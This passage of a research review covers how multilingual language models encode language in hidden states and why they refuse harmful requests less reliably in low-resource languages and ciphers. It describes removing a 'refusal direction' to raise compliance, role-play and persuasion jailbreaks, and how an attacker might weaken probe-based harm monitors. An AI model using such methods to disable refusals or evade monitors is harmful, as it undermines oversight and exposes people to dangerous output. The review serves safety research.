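Here m(s) is the meaning that all translations share, c(L) is an offset that all sentences in the language share, and r(s, L) is the remainder. Suppose m has length 10, each language's offset has length 3, these vectors are all at right angles to each other, and the remainder is zero. The cosine similarity between two translations is then 100 / 109, or about 0.92. A probe that measures only the French offset still gets 3 for every French sentence and 0 for every English one, so it tells the two languages apart without error.

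Misspelling can also produce an offset of this kind. The typo direction that Lee and Lee found in Korean questions is one example, since misspelled questions shifted along it whether or not the model understood them.

The remainder covers anything that depends on the combination of sentence and language. For example, no fixed German offset could account for "Schloss" meaning both "castle" and "lock". If the remainder is large, the sum explains little. Researchers test the sum by removing or exchanging the offset and checking what changes.

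### Early evidence from models that fill in blanks

The first systematic tests used multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R, which, like the original BERT, fill in missing words rather than write text from left to right. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, estimated each language's offset as the average of its sentence vectors and subtracted it from those vectors. They then trained a linear classifier to identify which of 73 languages a sentence was in, and separately tried to find each sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates in six languages.

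| Test | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Language identified, original vectors | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Language identified, offset subtracted | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| Translation found, original vectors | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| Translation found, offset subtracted | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Translation found, after a fitted linear map into English | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Subtracting the offset made translations easier to find, as the sum predicts, but it removed surprisingly little of the language information. Every language has the same average after the subtraction, so the classifier must be using other differences, such as how the vectors spread around that average. The last row also suggests that the languages differ by more than an offset. A linear map, which can rotate and stretch the vectors as well as shift them, did much better than a shift alone, though it also had the advantage of training on translated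 sentences.

With older word vectors, which are the same in every context, the subtraction worked almost perfectly. A classifier identified the language 99.5% of the time before the subtraction and 2.3% after it, which is chance level for the 44 languages in that test. Models that use context evidently encode language in more than one way. Libovický and colleagues also continued training mBERT with a penalty whenever a classifier could identify the language, but a new classifier still identified it from the averaged states 95.1% of the time.

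*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) examined how XLM-R's states vary around each language's average. For each of 88 languages, it identified the directions along which the states vary most, typically about 335 out of 768. Discarding everything outside a language's own directions barely affected the model's predictions. Substituting another language's average and directions made the predictions much worse, but in the middle layers, keeping the original average and replacing only the directions avoided most of that damage. The languages therefore occupy similarly shaped regions in different places.

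Moving a state from one language's region to another's changed the words the model predicted. To move it, the researchers added the difference between the two languages' averages and set the state to the new language's average along any direction that language hardly uses. The new language's share of predicted tokens rose from 10% to 47%, while the original language's share fell from 75% to 21%. Complete success would have brought the new language to about 75%, because most of the other tokens in normal predictions are numbers, punctuation and short letter sequences common to nearly all languages. The offset between languages partly determines which language this model outputs.

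Other directions depended little on which language the text was in. Nouns, verbs and adjectives separated along the same directions in different languages, even though the model had received no grammatical labels. A token's position in the text could also be read the same way in every language. That is less impressive, because XLM-R receives position in a language-neutral form at the input and only has to preserve it.

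### Switching language with a few hundred numbers

In models that generate text, a small part of the state can be enough to change the language. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) describes a test that needs only 50 sentences in the target language. The researchers averaged Llama-2-7B's states for these sentences at layer 20 and at the final layer, and picked out the 400 of 4,096 coordinates that differed most. They then gave the model an English sentence with an instruction to translate it into "a target language", without naming one, and overwrote the chosen coordinates at a single layer:

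h′[i] = α · μ[i] for the 400 chosen coordinates, and h′[i] = h[i] for the rest

Here μ is the target language's average state at the final layer and α sets the strength. Averaged over French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, the model wrote in the intended language 91.1% of the time. The figure was 96.9% for Llama-2-13B but 55.6% for Aya-23-8B.

The intervention also affected the meaning. At high strength, translations became more literal, and in one case the model translated "chain store" with a Chinese word for a physical chain. On a reading test with English passages and questions, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 51.1 to 20.5 when the intervention made it answer in another language. Much of that drop probably occurred because the model could no longer copy the answer from the passage, which made the task harder.

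Many of the chosen coordinates, though called "language-specific dimensions", are shared between languages. The Chinese and Japanese sets had 193 of 400 coordinates in common, and the French and Japanese sets had 88, while two random sets would share about 39. One reason may be that the selection method, which compares a middle layer with the final one, also picks out coordinates that grow with depth in every language. The researchers also tried a method that avoids this by comparing the target language with English at the final layer. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of the top 50 coordinates but only 44.6% of the top 400. A few dozen coordinates are probably closely tied to the output language, while the rest of the list depends heavily on the method.

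The other 3,696 numbers may still contain traces of the language, even though 400 are enough to switch it. Holmström and colleagues' probe could still identify the language after they had removed the main directions of the states.

### Language-specific neurons

Other researchers look for individual MLP neurons that are active mainly in one language. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced the selection method that Verma and colleagues later used to compare scripts. They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. For each neuron, they rescaled these frequencies across languages to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, which they called language activation probability entropy (LAPE).

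Suppose a neuron is active on 80% of French tokens and on 10% of tokens in each of two other languages. The rescaled frequencies are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.64. A neuron equally active in all three languages scores 1.10. The researchers required a neuron to score in the lowest 1% and to be active on a large share of tokens in at least one language (51.5% in Llama-2-70B). Without the second requirement, a neuron that fired only once, on a French word, would get a perfect score of 0.

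In Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, this gave about 23,000 neurons. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had over 1,000 each. English had 836 neurons, while each of the six other languages had around 5,000 or 6,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer special neurons for the language that dominates its training.

To see what the neurons do, they set them to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to everyday questions from 1 to 10:

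| Neurons set to zero | Answers in Chinese | Answers in French | Answers in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The damage was greatest in the matching language, but French answers suffered almost as much from the loss of Spanish neurons as from the loss of French ones. In one example, the researchers set the neurons for Simplified Chinese to zero and asked the model, in that language, to imagine reaching the summit of Everest. It answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. The answer was still about having climbed Everest, so the meaning survived much better than the written form.

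Activating a language's neurons can make a model answer in that language more often. Llama-2-70B often answered in the wrong language, and replied in Indonesian to only 40% of Indonesian questions. When Tang and colleagues raised the activation of the Indonesian neurons to its usual level for Indonesian text, that share rose to 99%, and the rated quality of the answers rose slightly.

The concentration of these neurons at both ends of the network suggests that some help convert the input into a shared form and others help convert it back. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, tested this by scoring neurons on what they do to the state, where LAPE considers only when they are active:

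score = average of [cos(h + a·v, C) − cos(h, C)]

Here h is the state just before the MLP adds its output, a is the neuron's activation, v is the vector it contributes, and C is the centre of the region. For neurons in layers 1 to 20, C was the midpoint between the average English state and the average state of the other language. For neurons in later layers, C was the other language's average state. A positive score means the neuron moves the state towards C.

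In Llama-3-8B, the researchers set the 1,000 best-scoring neurons from the earlier layers (about 0.2% of the model's neurons) to zero. The states for English sentences were then hardly more similar to the states for their Japanese translations than to those for unrelated Japanese sentences. Removing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers made almost no difference. Some of the effect could be general damage, since neurons that score well are probably more active than random ones.

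Languages share some of the neurons that lead into and out of the shared region. For the neurons leading in, the Dutch and Italian sets had a Jaccard overlap of 0.75, and the Japanese and Dutch sets 0.39. For those leading out, the overlaps were 0.51 and 0.23. On a two-dimensional map, Japanese and Korean states remained somewhat apart from the English, Dutch and Italian ones even in the middle layers, where translations are most alike.

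### How specific the neurons are

Later studies question whether LAPE finds neurons that a language depends on. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that, under LAPE's definition, a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. The score also depends on which other languages are in the sample, as in the comparison of romanized and native-script text.

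*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these neurons can be used to improve Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Nemo in languages where they do less well. Neither adjusting the activations nor fine-tuning the neurons brought consistent gains. Setting a language's neurons to zero made the models clearly worse at predicting text in that language, but it hardly lowered Llama's accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another, which in Hindi fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

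Their own results on a second task don't support their conclusion that zeroing does little harm to task performance. When Llama had to find exact answers in a passage, zeroing the LAPE neurons reduced its accuracy from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. Zeroing a mostly different set of neurons, chosen by another rule, caused almost no loss. The importance of "language neurons" therefore depends on both the task and how researchers choose them.

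Mondal and colleagues also argue that a neuron isn't truly off at zero, because negative activations can carry information too. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this by comparing each neuron's full range of activations across languages. In two models, intervening on the neurons chosen this way did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the intended language, without harming the others.

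Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, select neurons by how much they contribute to the output rather than how often they are active. They found that a neuron can matter much more for one language than for others and still help process all of them. According to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), neurons chosen with LAPE scored near zero in tests of whether the damage was specific to a language. It also notes that the CRANE experiments covered only one model family and three languages.

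Many of the neurons that Verma and colleagues selected for a language seem to respond to particular characters and words more than to grammar. Changing the script changed most of the selected neurons, while shuffling the words had much less effect. Among sparse features, the selection was most stable under shuffling for languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Japanese. Tang and colleagues' example also fits this interpretation, since the model lost Simplified characters but could still write Traditional ones.

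### Recovering the exact input

The evidence so far concerns broad properties such as language and script. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that a hidden state almost surely determines the exact prompt. "Injective" means that two different inputs never produce the same output. If this holds, "Hwo are yuo?" and "How are you?" can't produce identical hidden states, however well the model interprets the misspelling.

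Their proof treats the distance between the final states of any two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. The components of a transformer are smooth enough that this function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. It can't be zero for all weights, because some weights give the two prompts different final states, for instance by making attention carry the first differing token to the end. Weights chosen at random therefore have zero probability of falling in the thin set, and the researchers show that gradient descent doesn't push them into it.

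The theorem has exceptions, such as a model in which two tokens have exactly the same embedding. It also assumes exact numbers, while computers round them, so the researchers tested for collisions, which they defined as two states less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end.

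They also recovered the text with their algorithm, SIPIT, which works from left to right. Once it has recovered the first two tokens of a prompt, it runs the model with different candidates for the third and compares each resulting state with the observed one. Only the correct token produces a match. The algorithm uses gradients to rank the candidates, so it usually tests only a small part of the vocabulary. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, including ten made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also succeeded on 50 short prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, even though the researchers had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits.

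This method requires the model and the states at every position of a layer. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the text from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies recovery from final-layer states, likewise notes that there is only one answer and the difficulty is in computing it. The existing method already matters for privacy, because a company that stores a user's hidden states is in effect storing the user's text.

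### Why distinct states can still be nearly the same

This is consistent with the high similarity between a text and its altered versions, because injectivity only requires the distance between their states to be greater than zero. For example, two states of length 100 that lie 0.1 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.9999995, but the distance between them is still 100,000 times the threshold for a collision.

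The proof also doesn't show that the model uses the difference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to the model's output probabilities. If a model answers "Paris" with near certainty to both a correctly spelled question and a misspelled one, the two sets of probabilities will still differ, perhaps only in the tenth decimal place. That may be enough to identify the prompt, but it makes no difference to the user.

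The same distinction applies to the token erasure that Feucht and colleagues observed with linear probes. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the information isn't missing when a probe fails in this way. That is true of the state as a whole, but SIPIT finds the information by rerunning the model on one candidate after another, which the model's later layers can't do. Like a probe, those layers read the state through fixed weights, so a trace too faint or tangled for those weights to pick up has no practical effect on them.

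### Which traces the model uses

The best-supported use of surface information is choosing the language and script of the reply. Lindsey and colleagues changed the reply's language by replacing language features, Gurgurov and colleagues by replacing the outputs of a few attention heads, and Tang and colleagues by activating neurons. These interventions are stronger evidence that the model uses this information than a successful probe would be.

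Models also use spelling to copy text. Many have induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make the model more likely to continue in the same way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds that work in parallel. One copies individual tokens and is essential for repeating nonsense. The other attends to the ends of words, copies whole units of meaning, and helps translate single words. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word, so exact spelling and meaning reach the output by partly separate routes.

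This also means that the model can copy a word even if the word's last token doesn't preserve the spelling, because attention can still reach the fragments' own states at the earlier positions. Copying may also affect measurements of language. Bayazit and colleagues found that in late layers, the logit lens gave a clearer signal for the output language when the model only had to repeat a word than when it had to work out a missing one.

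The evidence on misspellings is more indirect. When Llama-3.1-8B replied that a question about "Crance" probably meant France, it must have had access to both the wrong spelling and the intended word. The token-copying heads could explain how a model quotes an error exactly, but the experiments with nonsense tokens don't show that it handles typos the same way.

Training can affect whether a trace changes the style of a reply. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B seemed to treat oddly split words as misspelled, but only the base version's spelling got worse.

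Some traces of a typo may make the model's answers worse. Probes can detect typos from the early layers onwards, and Tsuji and colleagues found that in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, more of the neurons that respond to typos were in the early layers when the model answered incorrectly. They suggest that some of these neurons normally have other functions, and that activating them by accident makes the word harder to recognise. This is only a correlation, since they didn't switch off the early neurons separately to see whether the answers improved.

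There is evidence that language models detect encoded text, but very little that they use this information. A model could use a feature that responds to base64 to start decoding or to reply in the same code. Researchers could test this by switching the feature off in a model that reads base64 well, then checking whether the model still interprets the message correctly and still identifies it as encoded. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

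## Recognising a harmful request in another language or encoding, and refusing it

Models refuse harmful requests much less reliably in languages with little training data. One reason may be that the hidden states keep traces of a request's language and spelling. Without those traces, a model that had learned to refuse in English would refuse in every form it could read. A model may also fail to refuse because it didn't understand the request.

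### Comprehension, recognition and triggering

| Failure | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The model can't work out what the request says | Ask it to restate the request in plain English |
| Recognition | The model understands the request, but its hidden states don't mark it as harmful | Apply a harm probe, and compare with harmless texts in the same form |
| Triggering | The hidden states mark the request as harmful, but the model doesn't refuse | Compare the probe's result with the reply, then strengthen the harm signal and see whether the model refuses |

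The restating test separates comprehension failures from recognition and triggering failures, and the harm probe separates those two from each other. Few studies use both tests. Many report only a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, so a confused or irrelevant reply counts as compliance.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They recovered the goal of 99.2% of harmful requests in English, but only 10.0 to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. When they understood a request in one of these languages, they gave harmful answers about as often as in English (71.0% against 67.9%). When they didn't, the rate fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. It may have stayed above half because the models partly understood the requests or because the web pages they had retrieved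 supplied the missing information.

A low harm score can likewise reflect poor language skills. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), models received long role-play prompts designed to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B didn't refuse, the harmfulness of its replies averaged 73 out of 100 in English and 51 in other languages. The study attributes the difference to weaker role-play in those languages, not to greater caution.

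### What mismatched generalization predicts

Mismatched generalization, the explanation proposed in *Jailbroken*, applies only to text that a model understands but that its safety training didn't cover. (Refusals can also fail for reasons unrelated to language or encoding, for example when a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.)

If this hypothesis about training and behaviour is right, the model's hidden states should contain the meaning of the request, but whatever safety training contributes should be missing or weak. If safety training teaches a model which requests are harmful, a harm probe should fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The probe should still work if the model learned this in pretraining and safety training only connects it to refusal, but recognising the harm should then fail to trigger a refusal.

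*Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory forum post about an open model, gives some support to the idea that the connection comes later. The post takes directions that separate harmful from harmless requests at different points in training and uses them as steering vectors in the finished model. Directions from late pretraining had the expected effect, but only modestly, while those from any stage after pretraining worked much better.

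### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

To tell recognition and triggering apart, researchers need separate measures of harmfulness and refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) got these by comparing a chat model's state at the last token of the user's instruction with its state at the last token of the whole prompt. The prompt ends with a few formatting markers, which follow the user's text and signal that the reply comes next. The researchers chose these two positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the markers were left out, which suggests that the refusal partly forms at the markers.

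At each position, they collected the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which of these two groups the model's mistakes resembled more:

lean(h) = cos(h, refused harmful group) − cos(h, accepted harmless group)

When the model went on to accept a harmful request, its internal state was still closer to the harmful group at the end of the instruction, but closer to the accepted group by the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite change. The state therefore reflects whether the request is harmful at the end of the instruction, and whether the model will refuse it by the end of the prompt.

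Zhao and colleagues acknowledge an objection to this reading, that the later state might also represent harmfulness and the model might simply have misjudged the requests it got wrong. To test this, they built a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama-2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either to a harmless request made the model refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't show whether the directions represented different things.

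They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A negative word here means that the request is harmless.

| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after changing the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

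The harmless requests alone would be weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the model already answered "No" to them. It answered "Certainly" to the harmful requests, and adding a direction that meant "this is harmful" should not have changed that answer. Adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote negative or declining words whatever they imply about the request. In a discussion with a reader, Zhao and colleagues accepted that this may be shallower than a true decision to decline.

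They also turned the harmfulness signal into a detector, Latent Guard, which assigns a request to whichever group its state at the end of the instruction most resembles. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for the content filter Llama Guard 3. The signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests. Many attacks of this kind therefore seem to cause triggering failures. However, the main tests didn't cover other languages or codes, and the instruction's last token was the only position near its end that worked as a measure of harmfulness in every model.

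*HARC* (2026) bases a defence on the distinction by fine-tuning a model to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, both in the prompt and in the reply.

### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether refusal works in the same way across 14 languages. They translated English requests automatically and computed a refusal direction for a language as

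r = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

They took the states from the formatting markers after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had found that the states represent refusal rather than harmfulness. Removing the English direction from a model's states sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more. Adding a direction reduced compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B complied with no harmful requests in most languages, and its compliance in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%.

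These interventions are good evidence that refusals in different languages depend on a shared direction. That makes it harder to explain why the models refuse so much less in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English, so the refusal signal is weaker. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which for each request is

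s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to requests of the same kind and b is the average distance to requests of the other kind. The average score is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
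| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the best separation, but the explanation fails for Yoruba, the language with by far the most compliance. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B both separate requests better in Yoruba than in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Yoruba requests forming compact groups, which can raise the separation score even if the groups are close together. They also point out that their analysis concerns the point where refusal is triggered, and that a model has to recognise harm before that.

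Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. With so little refusal left to remove, raw compliance rates say little about whether a direction works, so Ivanova calculated how much of the remaining room for change it used:

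Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The Belarusian direction transferred well, raising compliance in English to 93%, but the Bashkir direction left it at about 6%. When Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction while the model read Bashkir, compliance fell from 88% to 72% (Δ = −1.30), whereas removing a direction that carried refusal would have raised compliance.

Universality therefore seems to hold among languages in which the model already refuses fairly often. This is partly a result of the method, since researchers can't extract a good refusal direction from a language in which the model rarely refuses. The choice of layer may also matter, because Ivanova took the directions from layer 30, but the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik signal at layers 20 to 25. The study also didn't test comprehension, so some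 of the Bashkir and Tajik "compliance" may have been replies to requests that the model misread.

### Harm that is readable but not refused

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested recognition more directly, using 23 languages and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Khmer and Swahili. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they weren't just refusing at random.

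The researchers built a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and measured how far each request's state lay along it. They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request lies further along the direction than a random harmless one, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC was above 85% in most of the 23 languages, including some in which the models refused few harmful requests.

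But the scores had shifted downwards. Suppose in English, harmful requests score about 10, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 7. If harmful requests in Khmer score about 5 and harmless ones about −1, the AUROC is 100% in both languages, but the model refuses no harmful requests in Khmer. When Aziz and colleagues added more of the harmfulness direction, models refused many of the requests they had answered before, though more had to be added for lower-resource languages.

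This is compatible with the weak clustering that Wang and colleagues found. A silhouette score uses distances in the whole space of hidden states, most of which has nothing to do with harm, while the AUROC uses a single direction chosen to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The two groups can differ clearly along that direction even if they overlap in the full space.

Aziz and colleagues then trained a small classifier to decide when to add the harmfulness direction and when to remove it, and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from an average of about 34 percentage points to 54.5. Gemma-2 still answered some harmful requests, mostly ones the classifier had labelled harmless. Of the harmful requests that Qwen2.5 still answered, the classifier had correctly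 labelled two thirds as harmful, but the model answered them even after the researchers had added the direction. For Llama-3.1, about half had been labelled harmless and half harmful.

The study's title claims somewhat more than this evidence supports. A classifier error could mean that the model failed to recognise the request or that the classifier misclassified the model's internal states. The harmless comparison requests also came from a general collection of instructions, so the direction may partly detect dangerous topics rather than harmful aims. A model could pass that test by recognising only a few words.

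Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, reduced this problem by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the many specialised MLPs in a layer. At layer 11 of 19, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, and those for the Indian languages had about 0.95 with one another. The direction that separated refusals from answers was nearly at right angles to the harmfulness directions at every layer.

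Adding the harmfulness direction at a middle layer as the model wrote each token turned 65% of its harmful answers in Indian languages into refusals. It also made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of equal strength changed about 13% of the harmful answers. Adding the harmfulness direction in a single pass through the network did not change the output, so the refusal seems to build up as the model writes.

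Differences in which experts the model uses may explain why this step varies by language. At layer 11, the experts most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages (a Jaccard similarity of 0.43), but by the last layer the overlap had fallen to 0.03, no more than chance. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages isn't a failure to detect harm. However, their measurements suggest that detection is at least weaker in the Indian languages, because the harmful and harmless groups were much further apart in English (37.4 against 22 to 25). This matches the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found. Kompella and Mahajan's study covers only one reasoning model, which usually reasoned in English even when it answered in an Indian language.

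For these languages, then, much of the problem is that a weakened harm signal fails to trigger refusal. That fits the version of mismatched generalization in which safety training connects a model's existing knowledge to refusal in some contexts but not all. For languages that a model barely reads, failure to understand the request remains a likely explanation.

### Encoded requests and harmless controls

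With encoded text, models can fail in the other direction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four models harmful requests and harmless ones on matching themes, in plain text and with lookalike characters. All four models could read the altered text most of the time. These are the refusal rates:

| Model | Plain text, harmful | Plain text, harmless | Lookalikes, harmful | Lookalikes, harmless |
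|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

On the altered text, Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other three models did so less well than before. A test with only harmful requests would miss this and rate all four models as safe. The wording around the encoded text caused much of the decline. On two of the models, instructions announcing an encoding caused it even when the request itself was in plain text.

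A model can also seem safe because it fails to understand a request. When Zhang and colleagues used a decorative Unicode alphabet, Mistral couldn't read it and refused every request, harmful or not. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones in the same alphabet. These results differed from those for the lookalikes, so findings for one encoding don't necessarily apply to another.

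The researchers also followed one model through a published series of safety and instruction training stages. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in encoded text. Training helped with both, but encoded text stayed about 35 points behind. Mismatched generalization predicts this shortfall, but it doesn't predict that models would refuse more encoded requests overall. The researchers don't explain what happens inside the network, and they withdrew an earlier explanation based on probes.

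Maskey and colleagues provide evidence that a larger model can recognise harm in a cipher. They asked models to decode texts, not to act on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of harmless texts in the Caesar cipher without error, but only 64% of harmful instructions. Counting partial matches hardly raised the 64%, so the remaining outputs were probably refusals. With the Atbash cipher, exact matches fell from 90% for harmless texts to 58% for harmful instructions, but most of the text was still correct, which looks more like ordinary decoding errors than refusals. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the model may have recognised the harm only after writing out some of the plain text.

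### Harm probes before and after a model learns a cipher

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, looked for harm in the hidden states themselves. They trained linear probes on ordinary text to detect conversations about biological weapons and similar dangers. They then applied the probes to text in five ciphers that are rare in training data, first in the original Llama-3.1-8B and then in versions that they had taught to read each cipher. The probes stayed the same throughout. These are the AUROC scores of the researchers' own probe, which scored 99.9% on plain text:

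| How the cipher changes the text | Model can't read the cipher | Model has learned the cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces characters with code numbers | 61.3% | 98.0% |
| Reorders the letters in each word | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Replaces letters with grid coordinates | 61.5% | 97.1% |
| Swaps neighbouring letters | 64.2% | 98.9% |
| Replaces each letter with another | 61.5% | 98.7% |

Three other kinds of probe gave similar results. Across all four, the scores were 57 to 67% before the model learned the cipher and 96 to 99% afterwards. The early scores were slightly above chance, possibly because encoding preserves some properties of the text, such as its length.

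The encoded characters and the probe were the same before and after, so the improvement must come from how the model processed the text. A harm probe detects harm in the meaning the model has worked out, not in the characters, so a low score on a cipher the model can't read isn't a failure to recognise harm.

The result is also relevant to whether enciphered text comes to resemble plain text inside a network. A probe fitted to plain text could work on a newly learned cipher only if the states for both represent harm along similar directions. But the researchers didn't compare the full states, and each score covers a whole exchange, so the scores don't show at which token or layer the meaning appears.

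The experiment shows that recognition can follow quickly once a model understands a cipher, but not that it always does. These models learned the ciphers through additional training, and a model that learned base64 from web text may process it differently. He and colleagues also don't report how often the models refused the encoded requests, so it is unclear whether the harm signal that the probe detects so easily would trigger a refusal.

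### Monitors that read hidden states

A company can run such a probe while people use a model, and stop a reply when the probe's score gets too high. This doesn't depend on the model refusing, so it could catch triggering failures. A separate filter built on a weaker model may be unable to read an encoded request, as the results in *Unread or Unenforced?* suggest, but a probe uses the stronger model's own reading of the text.

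Monitoring a model's internal states can't help with text that the model hasn't decoded yet. If a model understands a cipher only by writing out the plain text, its states at the encoded tokens may contain no usable sign of harm. A monitor would then have to keep checking the states while the model writes its reasoning and reply. The probes that He and colleagues studied can do this because they produce a new score at every token.

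Transfer between languages looks promising. Probes that He and colleagues trained only on English scored an AUROC of 99.66% on other languages, against 99.74% for probes trained on many languages. But AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, and a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging them. If scores shift downwards in low-resource languages, as Aziz and colleagues found, a threshold set in English will miss harmful requests that the probe ranks correctly. In their tests, one or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language often improved the classification.

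A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations flags 10,000 in every million. On biological topics, He and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 98.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 82.2% on a version of the measure that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates. They report the cipher results only as ordinary AUROC, so it's unclear how well the probe would work on encoded text under realistic conditions.

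Many false alarms come from harmless text that uses dangerous-sounding words, such as a novelist asking for names of invented diseases. A method from He and colleagues reduced these errors by requiring several stretches of text to support a harmful label, but professional discussions full of technical terms still caused some. How well a probe works also depends on which activations it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for chemical weapons worked better on MLP outputs than on the residual stream, by 12 points on the stricter measure. Most studies of harmfulness and refusal directions used the residual stream, so they may underestimate how much information about harm a model has.

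None of the text in these tests was written to deceive the probe. He and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about a monitor could try to weaken or spread out the signal it relies on. Other defences act on the model's ability to produce harmful text, so they don't depend on detecting a harmful request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning a mechanism shared by different kinds of harmful output made replies less harmful in all three models and all ten languages tested.
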